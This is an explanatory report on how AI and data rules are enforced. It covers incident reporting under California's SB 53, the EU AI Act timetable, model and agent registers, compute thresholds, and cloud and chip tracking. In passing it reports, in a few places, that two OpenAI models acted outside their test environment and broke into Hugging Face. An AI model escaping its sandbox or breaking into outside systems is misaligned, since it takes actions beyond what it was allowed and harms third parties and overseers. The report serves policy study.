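# Enforcing AI and data rules: the institutions, tools and monitoring that regulators need

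## What has to exist before an AI rule can be enforced

Enforcement infrastructure is the institutions, records, tools and skills that must exist before anyone can enforce a rule. For artificial intelligence (AI), it includes registers of developers and systems, channels for reporting accidents, legal powers to demand documents or test a model, technical standards, auditors, and public authorities whose staff know how to use all of these. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place duties on companies developing powerful AI, and older data protection and consumer laws also apply to these companies. Public debate about these laws is mostly about their content. Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, note that debate over the EU's AI Act has focused on what counts as high risk and which uses to ban, although the Act can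 work only if companies and authorities develop the procedures, skills and tools to apply it.

### What one duty takes for granted

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability yet reached, to report serious incidents. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

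To enforce a rule, a regulator has to know which companies it applies to. Whether a company has trained a frontier model depends on how much computation it used, a figure kept in the company's own records. The rule also needs a definition that two careful readers would apply in the same way, which is difficult to write. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes one kind of reportable incident as a loss of control that results in injury or major property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the same kind of incident as a loss of control causing death or bodily injury, with no mention of property. A company whose model wrecked a database but hurt nobody could reach different conclusions about whether to report it, depending on which summary it read.

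Enforcement also requires a channel for reporting incidents, which the Office of Emergency Services must set up for developers and the public, and staff who can assess the reports. According to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Staff must use this brief account to distinguish a routine fault from an early sign of something worse. Finally, there must be a sanction, in this case a civil penalty that the state attorney general can seek.

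All of this still assumes that the company noticed the incident and chose to treat it as reportable. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By then, the EU's obligations for providers of the most advanced models had applied for nearly a year, but the powers to enforce them had not yet taken effect.

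### The enforcement chain

The same assumptions recur for almost any duty, and they fall into an order. An enforcement chain runs through these steps:

1. The authority knows which companies and systems the rule covers.
2. Somebody notices a possible breach, and word of it reaches the authority.
3. The authority obtains documents, logs or access to the model that show what happened.
4. It measures the evidence against a standard and reaches a decision that survives a challenge in court.
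5. The company pays, or changes or withdraws its system, and the authority checks that it has done so.

An agency that is strong at one step cannot make up for failure at an earlier one. Excellent engineers can do nothing about a breach the agency never hears of, and a prompt report is no use if the company has lawfully deleted the logs. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a chapter in a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, quotes the policy researcher Alex Engler on what many US agencies lack: authority to make companies retain data, code, models and documentation, authority to subpoena them, the technical ability to audit systems, and authority to write rules for their use. The first two belong to the evidence step. An agency that lacks only the power to require retention may subpoena records that the company has already deleted.

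### Rules and the machinery that produces them

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) argues that AI policy has concentrated on substantive rules, such as limits on what a model may do, and taken for granted the legal infrastructure that produces and applies them. That infrastructure consists of institutions and processes, and the laws that create them.

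Hadfield argues that governments struggle to write detailed requirements for frontier AI models because they cannot study them as they would other products. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it, using published physics or biology to predict how it will behave. Most knowledge of how frontier models are built stays inside the companies that build them, protected by trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements. Outside researchers cannot afford to reproduce the models, and no established science predicts what a larger one will be able to do. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, since repealed, required some developers to share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model) but did not specify which tests to run. Hadfield proposes first building the institutions that would let a government learn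 what to require: registers of frontier models and of autonomous AI agents, and a market of licensed private regulators.

Infrastructure is less neutral than the distinction suggests, because somebody has to decide who must register and what outcomes a licensed regulator must secure, and those substantive choices create winners and losers. Hadfield also rests much of her case on the claim that AI is a transformative technology that will upset ordinary methods of regulation, which other scholars dispute. The practical point does not depend on that claim, though, because the best evidence for it comes from a conventional law modelled on product safety.

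The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and were delayed by sixteen months. Those for systems built into certain regulated products were due to apply from 2 August 2027 and were delayed by a year. The preamble explains that both the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate those authorities and a single point of contact, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). The preamble also cites higher compliance costs than expected, which lawmakers traced partly to the same delays, because a company without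 a standard to follow has to spend more to work out what the law requires.

### Rules that nobody can carry out

Besides delay, another danger is a rule that no company could obey or no agency could check, however long they had. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four popular proposals for the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It considers whether each is technically feasible, meaning that engineers agree on a way to do what it requires, and institutionally feasible, meaning that the executive branch has the capacity to develop and apply it.

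Even disclosure rules, which should be the easiest to enforce, may require information that does not exist. A regulator can order companies to publish whatever is "relevant" and leave them to collect it, but developers cannot reliably forecast a project's effects, and researchers have not settled how to measure interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. Where the information does exist, an agency still has to know what to ask for and spend money checking the answers. Institutions were less prepared for auditing. When Guha and colleagues wrote, no US agency was well placed or well funded to audit AI systems, and handing the work to private auditors raised the problem of keeping them independent of the companies that pay them.

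A feasible rule may still fail to address the problem it was written to solve. The article calls this regulatory mismatch. In its example, inspecting the laboratories that synthesise genetic material might do more than restricting language models to reduce the risk that chatbots will help people make biological weapons. Regulatory goals can also conflict, because checking a system for bias may require the personal data that a privacy rule discourages companies from holding.

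The article concludes with caution about heavy regulation but still recommends some measures. It favours reporting of adverse events, which needs little technical capacity and tells government about risks that only companies can see, and public oversight of third-party auditors. It opposes a single AI super-regulator and warns legislators not to assume that principles such as fairness will automatically translate into tests. This is close to Hadfield's position, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the article, also joined her in proposing a national register of models. The disagreement is over how much capacity an agency needs before a duty is imposed. Agencies often acquire expertise by doing the work, so requiring full capacity first could postpone a rule forever. A small staff is enough to start a reporting duty, but not a licensing scheme that blocks products until an official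 approves them.

### When breaking the rule pays

A simple calculation shows what a weak step costs. It follows the economic theory of deterrence that Gary Becker set out in the 1960s. Let G be the firm's gain from a breach, F the fine, and p the probability that a breach ends in the firm paying that fine. A firm that cares only about money complies when

G < p × F.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps in the chain gives p, if each rate is measured only among the cases that got through the previous step.

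Suppose a firm saves €20 million by skipping a required safety measure and the fine is €100 million. The authority already knows the firm falls under the rule. It has a 0.5 chance of detecting the breach, a 0.6 chance of then obtaining enough evidence, a 0.7 chance of reaching a decision that stands, and a 0.8 chance of collecting the fine.

p = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168

The expected fine is €16.8 million, so the breach is profitable, even though the nominal fine is five times the gain and each step has at least a 0.5 probability of success. If the authority raises the probability of detection from 0.5 to 0.8, p rises to 0.269 and the expected fine to €26.9 million, which makes the breach unprofitable. If p stayed the same, the legislature would have to set the fine above €119 million to get the same result.

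Small improvements do the most good at the weakest step. The firm breaks even at p = 0.2. Adding 0.1 to the detection rate raises p from 0.168 to 0.202, just enough to deter the firm, while adding 0.1 to the collection rate raises it only to 0.189. Taking away the profit also helps. If the authority can strip the firm of its €20 million as well as fine it, the expected loss rises to 0.168 × €120 million, or €20.2 million, slightly more than the profit. This is part of the appeal of remedies such as ordering a company to delete a model it built unlawfully.

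Statutes cap F, sometimes at a low level. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut the maximum penalties in its frontier-model law to a tenth of their original level. A first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones at most $3 million instead of $30 million. This brings the law close to California's cap of $1 million per violation. The large developers these laws target have annual revenues above $500 million. At p = 0.168, a single violation with a $1 million maximum fine carries an expected penalty of $168,000. Better enforcement cannot always offset a tenfold cut in the fine, because p would have to rise tenfold and cannot exceed 1. The EU caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, and the expected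 fine at the same p is about €50 million.

The model leaves out a good deal, most obviously reputation, which can work earlier in the chain than a fine does. If customers worth €7 million leave as soon as a breach becomes known, the firm in the example loses another €3.5 million on average from detection alone, and the breach is no longer profitable. Many firms also comply in good faith, because the law requires it or their staff insist. A clear standard helps these firms much more than a larger fine, which has little effect on them, because they cannot follow a duty they do not understand. Firms also act on their own estimate of p, which may be far from the true value. A firm that has never seen a competitor punished may put it near zero, while one with a nervous legal department may put it much too high.

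Research on financial disclosure is mixed on whether mandatory reporting needs stronger enforcement to work. Guha and colleagues cite one study of international accounting rules in which the benefits of mandatory reporting appeared mainly where regulators had stepped up enforcement at the same time. They also cite a study of hedge funds that found benefits without such enforcement, but the people reading those disclosures were sophisticated investors. Most people affected by an AI system lack both the investors' expertise and their freedom to take their business elsewhere, so the accounting study is probably the better guide for AI rules.

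### The laws in force

The EU AI Act is the broadest of the laws. It bans some practices, regulates high-risk systems, and requires certain systems to disclose that they are AI. It also places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the Omnibus amendments to 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The timetable below follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for the date for older models, which comes from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

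| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; deadline for states to name authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins for general-purpose models, prohibitions and transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content |
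| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The change will be gradual even on the last two dates, because a high-risk system whose type and model was already on the market is generally exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Since August the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

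The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers AI when a company uses personal data to train it or to make decisions about people. Organisations must be able to show that they comply, and can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation. When a company is active in several countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads under a "one-stop shop" system and must cooperate with the others. Lawmakers adopted further procedural rules for these cross-border cases in 2025, which apply from April 2027.

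The United States has no comparable federal statute on AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which Congress enacted in 1938. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The ban is broad enough for the FTC to act against AI companies without waiting for a new law. Its weakness is that the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach. Instead, the agency obtains an order, most often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company later violates that order.

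California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to report incidents, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of the risks they find in using their own models internally. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 in a version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services with power to write rules. Only the attorney general, not private citizens, can sue under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Both state laws may face federal challenges. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge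 state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a light national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Why so little is known about how enforcement works

Several of these powers are too new to have produced many cases. The AI Office has had its powers for four months, the EU's high-risk duties will not apply for a year or more, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

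Age is only part of the explanation, because authorities settle much of their business without a judgment. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and a provider discuss how to meet the rules, as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers held in reserve if talks are not enough. Under the Omnibus, companies can also offer commitments that the AI Office can make binding. FTC settlements are public, but no court has to decide whether the FTC read the law correctly or whether the remedy was within its powers. These approaches can be quicker and cheaper than litigation, but they leave later companies and regulators without a reasoned ruling to follow.

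Much of the remaining evidence is confidential, often for good reason. Whistleblowers need protection, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The AI Office treats information from its complaint and whistleblower tools as confidential, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. So if a developer filed a poor report, outsiders could not tell whether the state had missed the problem or quietly corrected it.

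## Registers and compute records: knowing who must comply

A register is a list that a person, company or product must join before doing something the law controls. Americans register their cars, manufacturers register medical devices with the Food and Drug Administration, and companies register share offerings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hadfield found no such list for AI in the United States. An AI developer there files the same business papers as any other firm, and officials cannot tell from them whether the developer is training a frontier model.

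The designers of a register must decide what triggers the duty to register, what registrants must disclose, who can read the entries, who checks them, and what happens if an entry is false or missing. These choices affect one another. For example, officials who want candid accounts of a model's weaknesses will probably have to keep those accounts secret, which would prevent outsiders from spotting false ones.

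### A register of frontier models

In July 2023 Hadfield, Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register in which developers would have to enter the most advanced models before deploying them in the country. They suggested an initial threshold just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available, and expected to move it over time. They chose that size because it was roughly the limit of what the government knew about, and did not claim that danger begins there.

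The developer would disclose how much computation and data it had used in training, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the nature and sources of the data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. It would face penalties for an incomplete or fraudulent entry, but would not have to pass a test or meet a standard. Only the government could read the disclosures, as with tax returns. The staff who read them would develop the expertise to advise on later rules.

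Under the proposal, customers would do much of the enforcement. A business that bought a model, or services based on one, without verifying that the model was registered would risk a penalty, just as an American employer does for failing to check that a new worker may lawfully work in the country. A foreign developer would have to register to sell in the country, even if it had no office there. The authority would spend less time looking for unregistered models, because their developers would lose commercial customers.

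The same check would let officials stop a model quickly. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that others had not tested for, the authority could suspend the affected registrations, and buyers would have to stop using those models. Hadfield suggests that software might verify registration every time a customer's program sends a request to a model. Suspensions would then take effect almost immediately, but every product built on a registered model would depend on the register staying online. Daily checks would be less vulnerable to outages, but a suspension could take up to a day to take effect.

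A hospital that buys access to a model can confirm that the model has a register entry, but it cannot tell whether the developer understated the computation used or left out an alarming test result. Officials would still have to check the entry's contents themselves or send someone who can.

Developers may object to the burden. Hadfield replies that a well-run company should already know what it is building, and that the list should stay short. This is convincing for computation, parameters and data quantities, which engineers record anyway, but less so for "known risks". A company that faces penalties for omissions may send thousands of pages, or have lawyers describe the risks in terms too general to be wrong.

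Keeping the register confidential protects trade secrets, but it prevents researchers and journalists from noticing when officials ignore a warning. The register would also hold the weaknesses of every leading model in one place, which would attract spies. Buyers must be able to see which models have a valid registration, so the register could not be wholly secret. It would be sensible to publish each model's name, developer and status and restrict access to the technical file.

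Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fit the scheme badly. Hadfield set them aside on the grounds that they were considerably smaller than GPT-4, but that claim was already doubtful by July 2024, when Meta released a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. By most outside estimates, it took more computation to train than GPT-4. The authority could require Meta to register before release and require cloud companies to check the registration if they host the model for paying customers, but it could not recall the copies on other people's machines.

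Internal use is harder still. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for its own processes should have to verify that the model is registered. A developer that uses its own unreleased model is a larger problem, because there is no buyer to check registration. OpenAI, for example, was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face. To cover such cases, the duty to register would have to begin at training or first internal use rather than at deployment to customers.

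### Registers already in law

The European Union and China have each written registration into law, with quite different aims.

| Register | Who must enter | Main contents | Who can read it | If an entry is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US model register | Developers deploying a frontier model | Computation, data, tests, known risks | Government | Penalties for developer and buyer; suspension |
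| EU database of AI systems | Providers of listed high-risk systems; public bodies that use them | Provider, purpose, market status, countries of sale | The public, with exceptions | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU notification of general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Evidence that the model meets the test, and any counter-argument | AI Office; the public list gives models | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
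| China's algorithm filings | Providers of services able to influence public opinion | Service, type of algorithm, self-assessment | Cyberspace Administration; the public sees a summary | Warning, cancelled filing, fine of up to 100,000 yuan |

The EU database covers AI systems such as a program that ranks job applicants. The provider enters the system before selling it. A public body must also register itself and its use of the system, but a private employer or bank does not have to. A rejected applicant could therefore learn that a ranking tool is on the market, but not whether the company that rejected her uses it.

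Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a secure, non-public section with less information, according to Springlex's copy of the 2024 Act. *Article 49, EU AI Act* allows only the Commission and certain national authorities to access this section, and requires systems for critical infrastructure to be registered nationally instead. People affected by systems in these areas often have little chance of discovering them by other means, so oversight depends heavily on whether the authorities read the entries.

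The database may be most useful for finding companies that have declared themselves exempt. A provider can decide that its system, although used in a listed area, poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task. It must still register the system and write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, and national authorities can ask to see that reasoning. An official who found ten CV-ranking tools registered as high-risk and an eleventh registered as exempt would know which file to request. The European Union kept the registration duty in the 2026 Omnibus but reduced the information required, so officials will have to request more files to find the doubtful exemptions.

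The AI Act's registration requirement for high-risk systems formally remained applicable from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. Most of the other requirements for those systems do not apply until December 2027. A count of entries today would therefore be a poor guide to how many systems the Act will eventually cover.

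Under a separate process for general-purpose models, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The main test is a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training computation, so a company that has planned its training run may have to notify before the run ends. The company can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and must publish a list of the models subject to the extra duties. This process is closer to the Hadfield proposal than the database is, but buyers have no duty to consult the list.

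Since March 2022, China has required providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion to file with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launch. Rules for public chatbots and other generative services followed in August 2023. By the Administration's count, 302 generative services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Services display their filing numbers, which other companies can check. Shortly before the 2023 rules took effect, Apple removed ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store, telling developers that they lacked the required permits. The risk of losing access to an app store's millions of customers can give a company more reason to register than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

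China's registration process for generative services is more like licensing than listing. Hadfield cites a 2024 draft security standard that requires a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly". The American proposal deliberately leaves out any such test. A government that can refuse registration because it dislikes a model's answers can use that power to censor, and a later amendment could add the same power to a register that began as a list of names.

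### Tracing an AI agent to a person

Registering an AI model does not identify who is using it. An AI agent takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with tools, for example by sending emails, running code or agreeing contracts. Hadfield uses an example from Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, in which an agent is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might order stock, rent warehouse space and hire people, and any supplier left unpaid would need to know whom to sue.

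A supplier may be unable to identify the user who instructed an AI agent, even though that user is the obvious person to hold to the rules. In mid-2025, agents still needed users to type in their names and card details for each purchase, so suppliers had a name for each order. An agent that works alone for days may leave no such record.

Company law solved a similar problem long ago. A company doing business in an American state must name someone there who will accept legal papers on its behalf, so a creditor does not have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield would give agents an equivalent public record. Tracing one could work like this:

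1. The person or company deploying the agent registers a legal name and address and receives an identifier for the agent.
2. The agent presents the identifier when it places an order, with a cryptographic signature so that an impostor cannot simply copy the number.
3. The supplier's software checks that the registration is valid and saves the result.
4. If the bill goes unpaid, the supplier looks up the responsible party and serves the papers.

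Even with a register, a legislature would still have to decide who should be liable. It could choose the user, the developer of the underlying model or, more radically, the agent itself. Hadfield thinks holding agents liable may eventually become practical because tracing every transaction back to an individual is expensive, which is also why companies became legal persons. An agent that could be sued would need assets or insurance to pay any judgment against it. If suppliers were also required to refuse unregistered agents, cancelling an agent's registration would remove most of its commercial usefulness.

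Private schemes have arrived before public ones. In September 2025 Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed records to show what a user authorised an agent to buy. Visa followed in October with the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents sign their requests so that a shop can tell them from other automated traffic. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened a standards initiative on agents that includes their identity and authorisation. These efforts are technical and voluntary. Hadfield notes that a private scheme can manage relations among its members, but an outsider harmed by an agent has not agreed to its terms.

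Identifying an agent also depends on someone asking it for identification. A shop can refuse an order from an agent that provides none, but an agent can break into a computer without identifying itself, and one that operates an ordinary web browser can look like a human customer. Agent registers would help most with unpaid bills and disputed contracts. Investigators of a break-in would still need records held by the victim and the company running the model.

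### What a compute threshold measures

Laws aimed at frontier models need a trigger that a company can calculate, and most use a compute threshold: an amount of computation used in training above which duties apply. The unit is a single arithmetic operation, such as one addition or multiplication. For most language models, a good estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter, for a total of about six.

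A model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹), trained on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10¹³), needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 4% below California's threshold of 10²⁶. With 42 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.008 × 10²⁶ and the model would also meet California's definition, although 5% more text is unlikely to make it noticeably more dangerous. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵.

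Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. If the model in the example had 3.2 trillion parameters but used an eighth of them for each token, the correct answer would still be 9.6 × 10²⁵, but a regulator who entered all 3.2 trillion would get 7.7 × 10²⁶. The formula also misses some of the compute used in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, because the model has to generate its attempts as well as learn from them. California's statute counts this later training towards the total, and the EU's text refers to the cumulative amount of compute.

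Training compute became a popular trigger for regulation because developers can predict it before training begins, whereas testing a model's abilities requires a finished model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. The paper also advises regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

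### Frontier models below the line

The case for that advice became much stronger in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes him as adding that many used "considerably less" and says a colleague confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning.

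A threshold of 10²⁶ can therefore miss some of the world's most capable models. California's incident-reporting duty would not cover a model just below the threshold. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that reliance on this threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If so, the company remains a frontier developer under Californian law and keeps its general duties, even though the model-specific duties do not apply to its smaller models. Another developer could conceivably build a comparable model without crossing that threshold, and would then have no duties under that law.

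The disclosure also showed how poorly outsiders had estimated these numbers. Nesov had put the initial training of some Claude models at 3 × 10²⁶ and now thinks the true figure was several times lower. A regulator working from public estimates would have wrongly placed them above California's threshold. A threshold therefore needs to come with a duty to disclose the calculation and a way to check it.

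The threshold will also become outdated as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that pace, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to produce would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and would fall below the EU's threshold after about fifteen months. The rate is uncertain and varies between tasks, but even a much slower one would undermine a fixed threshold within a few years.

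Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That counts in the proposal's favour, though Anthropic cannot confirm its belief because it cannot see its rivals' figures.

A lower threshold covers many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, concludes, contrary to Anthropic, that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. Each is partly right. Ordinary models cross a fixed threshold as computation gets cheaper, while exceptional ones stay under it as algorithms improve, so no single number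 can solve both problems.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that captures every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would limit the number of models covered, with a median forecast of only 14 to 16 new ones a year. However, the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, and an efficient model could still fall below the threshold if a competitor trained a much larger one.

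Other measures of training are also incomplete. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives some of Kaplan's counter-evidence. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Comparisons between the companies are rough because they measure loss on different data, but the Claude figures alone show that later training can add considerable capability that pretraining loss does not measure. Kaplan prefers to test finished models for their capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring, and to measure how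 much AI contributes to building its successors.

Those tests are closer to what lawmakers worry about, but they are slower, costlier and easier to dispute. The best arrangement is probably a low compute threshold that triggers a short, cheap filing. Tests or a formal designation would then trigger heavier duties. EU law already provides for most of this, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations after considering its capabilities and reach. California's law relies on a state department to recommend changes to its definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

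### Customer checks by cloud providers

An authority can check a filing against the hardware, because training compute also equals the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the training time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40% of peak speed, 25,000 H100s perform 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. In the same time, 2,500 H100s reach 10²⁵.

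Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Hadfield and colleagues, 2024) includes reports from cloud providers among several ways to make AI development visible to governments. The idea resembles the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify customers' identities and report suspicious transactions.

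A provider can use rental records to calculate the most computation a customer could have performed. It cannot easily tell whether the chips were used to train a model or to answer users' questions, and it learns nothing about the finished model's abilities. A customer can also split a training run between providers. If a developer performs half of a 1.5 × 10²⁶ run with one provider and moves the partly trained model to another, each provider has a record of only 7.5 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold. To detect the full run, somebody would have to combine the providers' reports and recognise that two differently named customers were the same company.

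Cloud checks also miss companies that own their data centres. Watching only the famous laboratories would not be enough either, because Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest is presumably used for ordinary work, but a regulator would have to search it to find an unknown developer.

Few laws require such checks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal is not binding, and in January 2025 President Trump repealed the Biden order that had directed the department to propose the model-training reports. The repealed order had also told companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to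 about 100,000 H100 chips.

US export law gives cloud companies a reason to investigate suspicious foreign customers. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned them that they may need a licence if they know a customer will use advanced chips to train models for Chinese military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and it listed warning signs to look for. This does not produce a list of everyone training a frontier model. The EU AI Act places its notification duty on the model's provider and places no similar duty on the company renting out the chips.

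### Following the chips

Chip tracking starts earlier, with the sale of the hardware. Sastry and colleagues argue that computation is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it depends on physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain. One of their options is an international register with an entry for each AI chip, updated whenever the chip is sold or transferred. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and check serial numbers against the register.

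Timing a chip's replies can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but it can appear nearer only if someone has extracted its secret key and answers on its behalf. The method can show that a chip remains in roughly the permitted region, but not what it is computing.

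American export controls already require licences for many sales of advanced chips, but a licence does not show regulators where a chip goes after the sale. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a location check on exported chips. Nvidia has developed location software, but customers can choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably would not.

A regulator needs records from inside the company to learn what the chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer keep a database of all the computation it uses. Each entry would list the chip hours and details such as the user, the model and the type of work, and an independent auditor would verify the published totals. They concede that their basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that additional measures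 could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports voluntarily how the company divides its computation, and promises outside evaluators access to internal data. A voluntary report helps work out what a compulsory one should contain, but the company can stop publishing it at any time.

Kaplan's figures affect all of these methods, because a secret project is easier to hide when it needs fewer chips. backslashN called them "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying computation. Nesov was less pessimistic. By his rough estimate, a developer using the newest techniques would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Anthropic's Fable 5.0, and a cluster of 25,000 chips running for four months is difficult to conceal. If a similar model needed only a tenth as many operations,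 inspectors would be looking for 2,500 chips, which could sit among the machines of an ordinary commercial data centre. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. That advice becomes harder to follow as efficiency improves, because inspectors looking for dangerous projects have to search more of the computing that everybody else uses.

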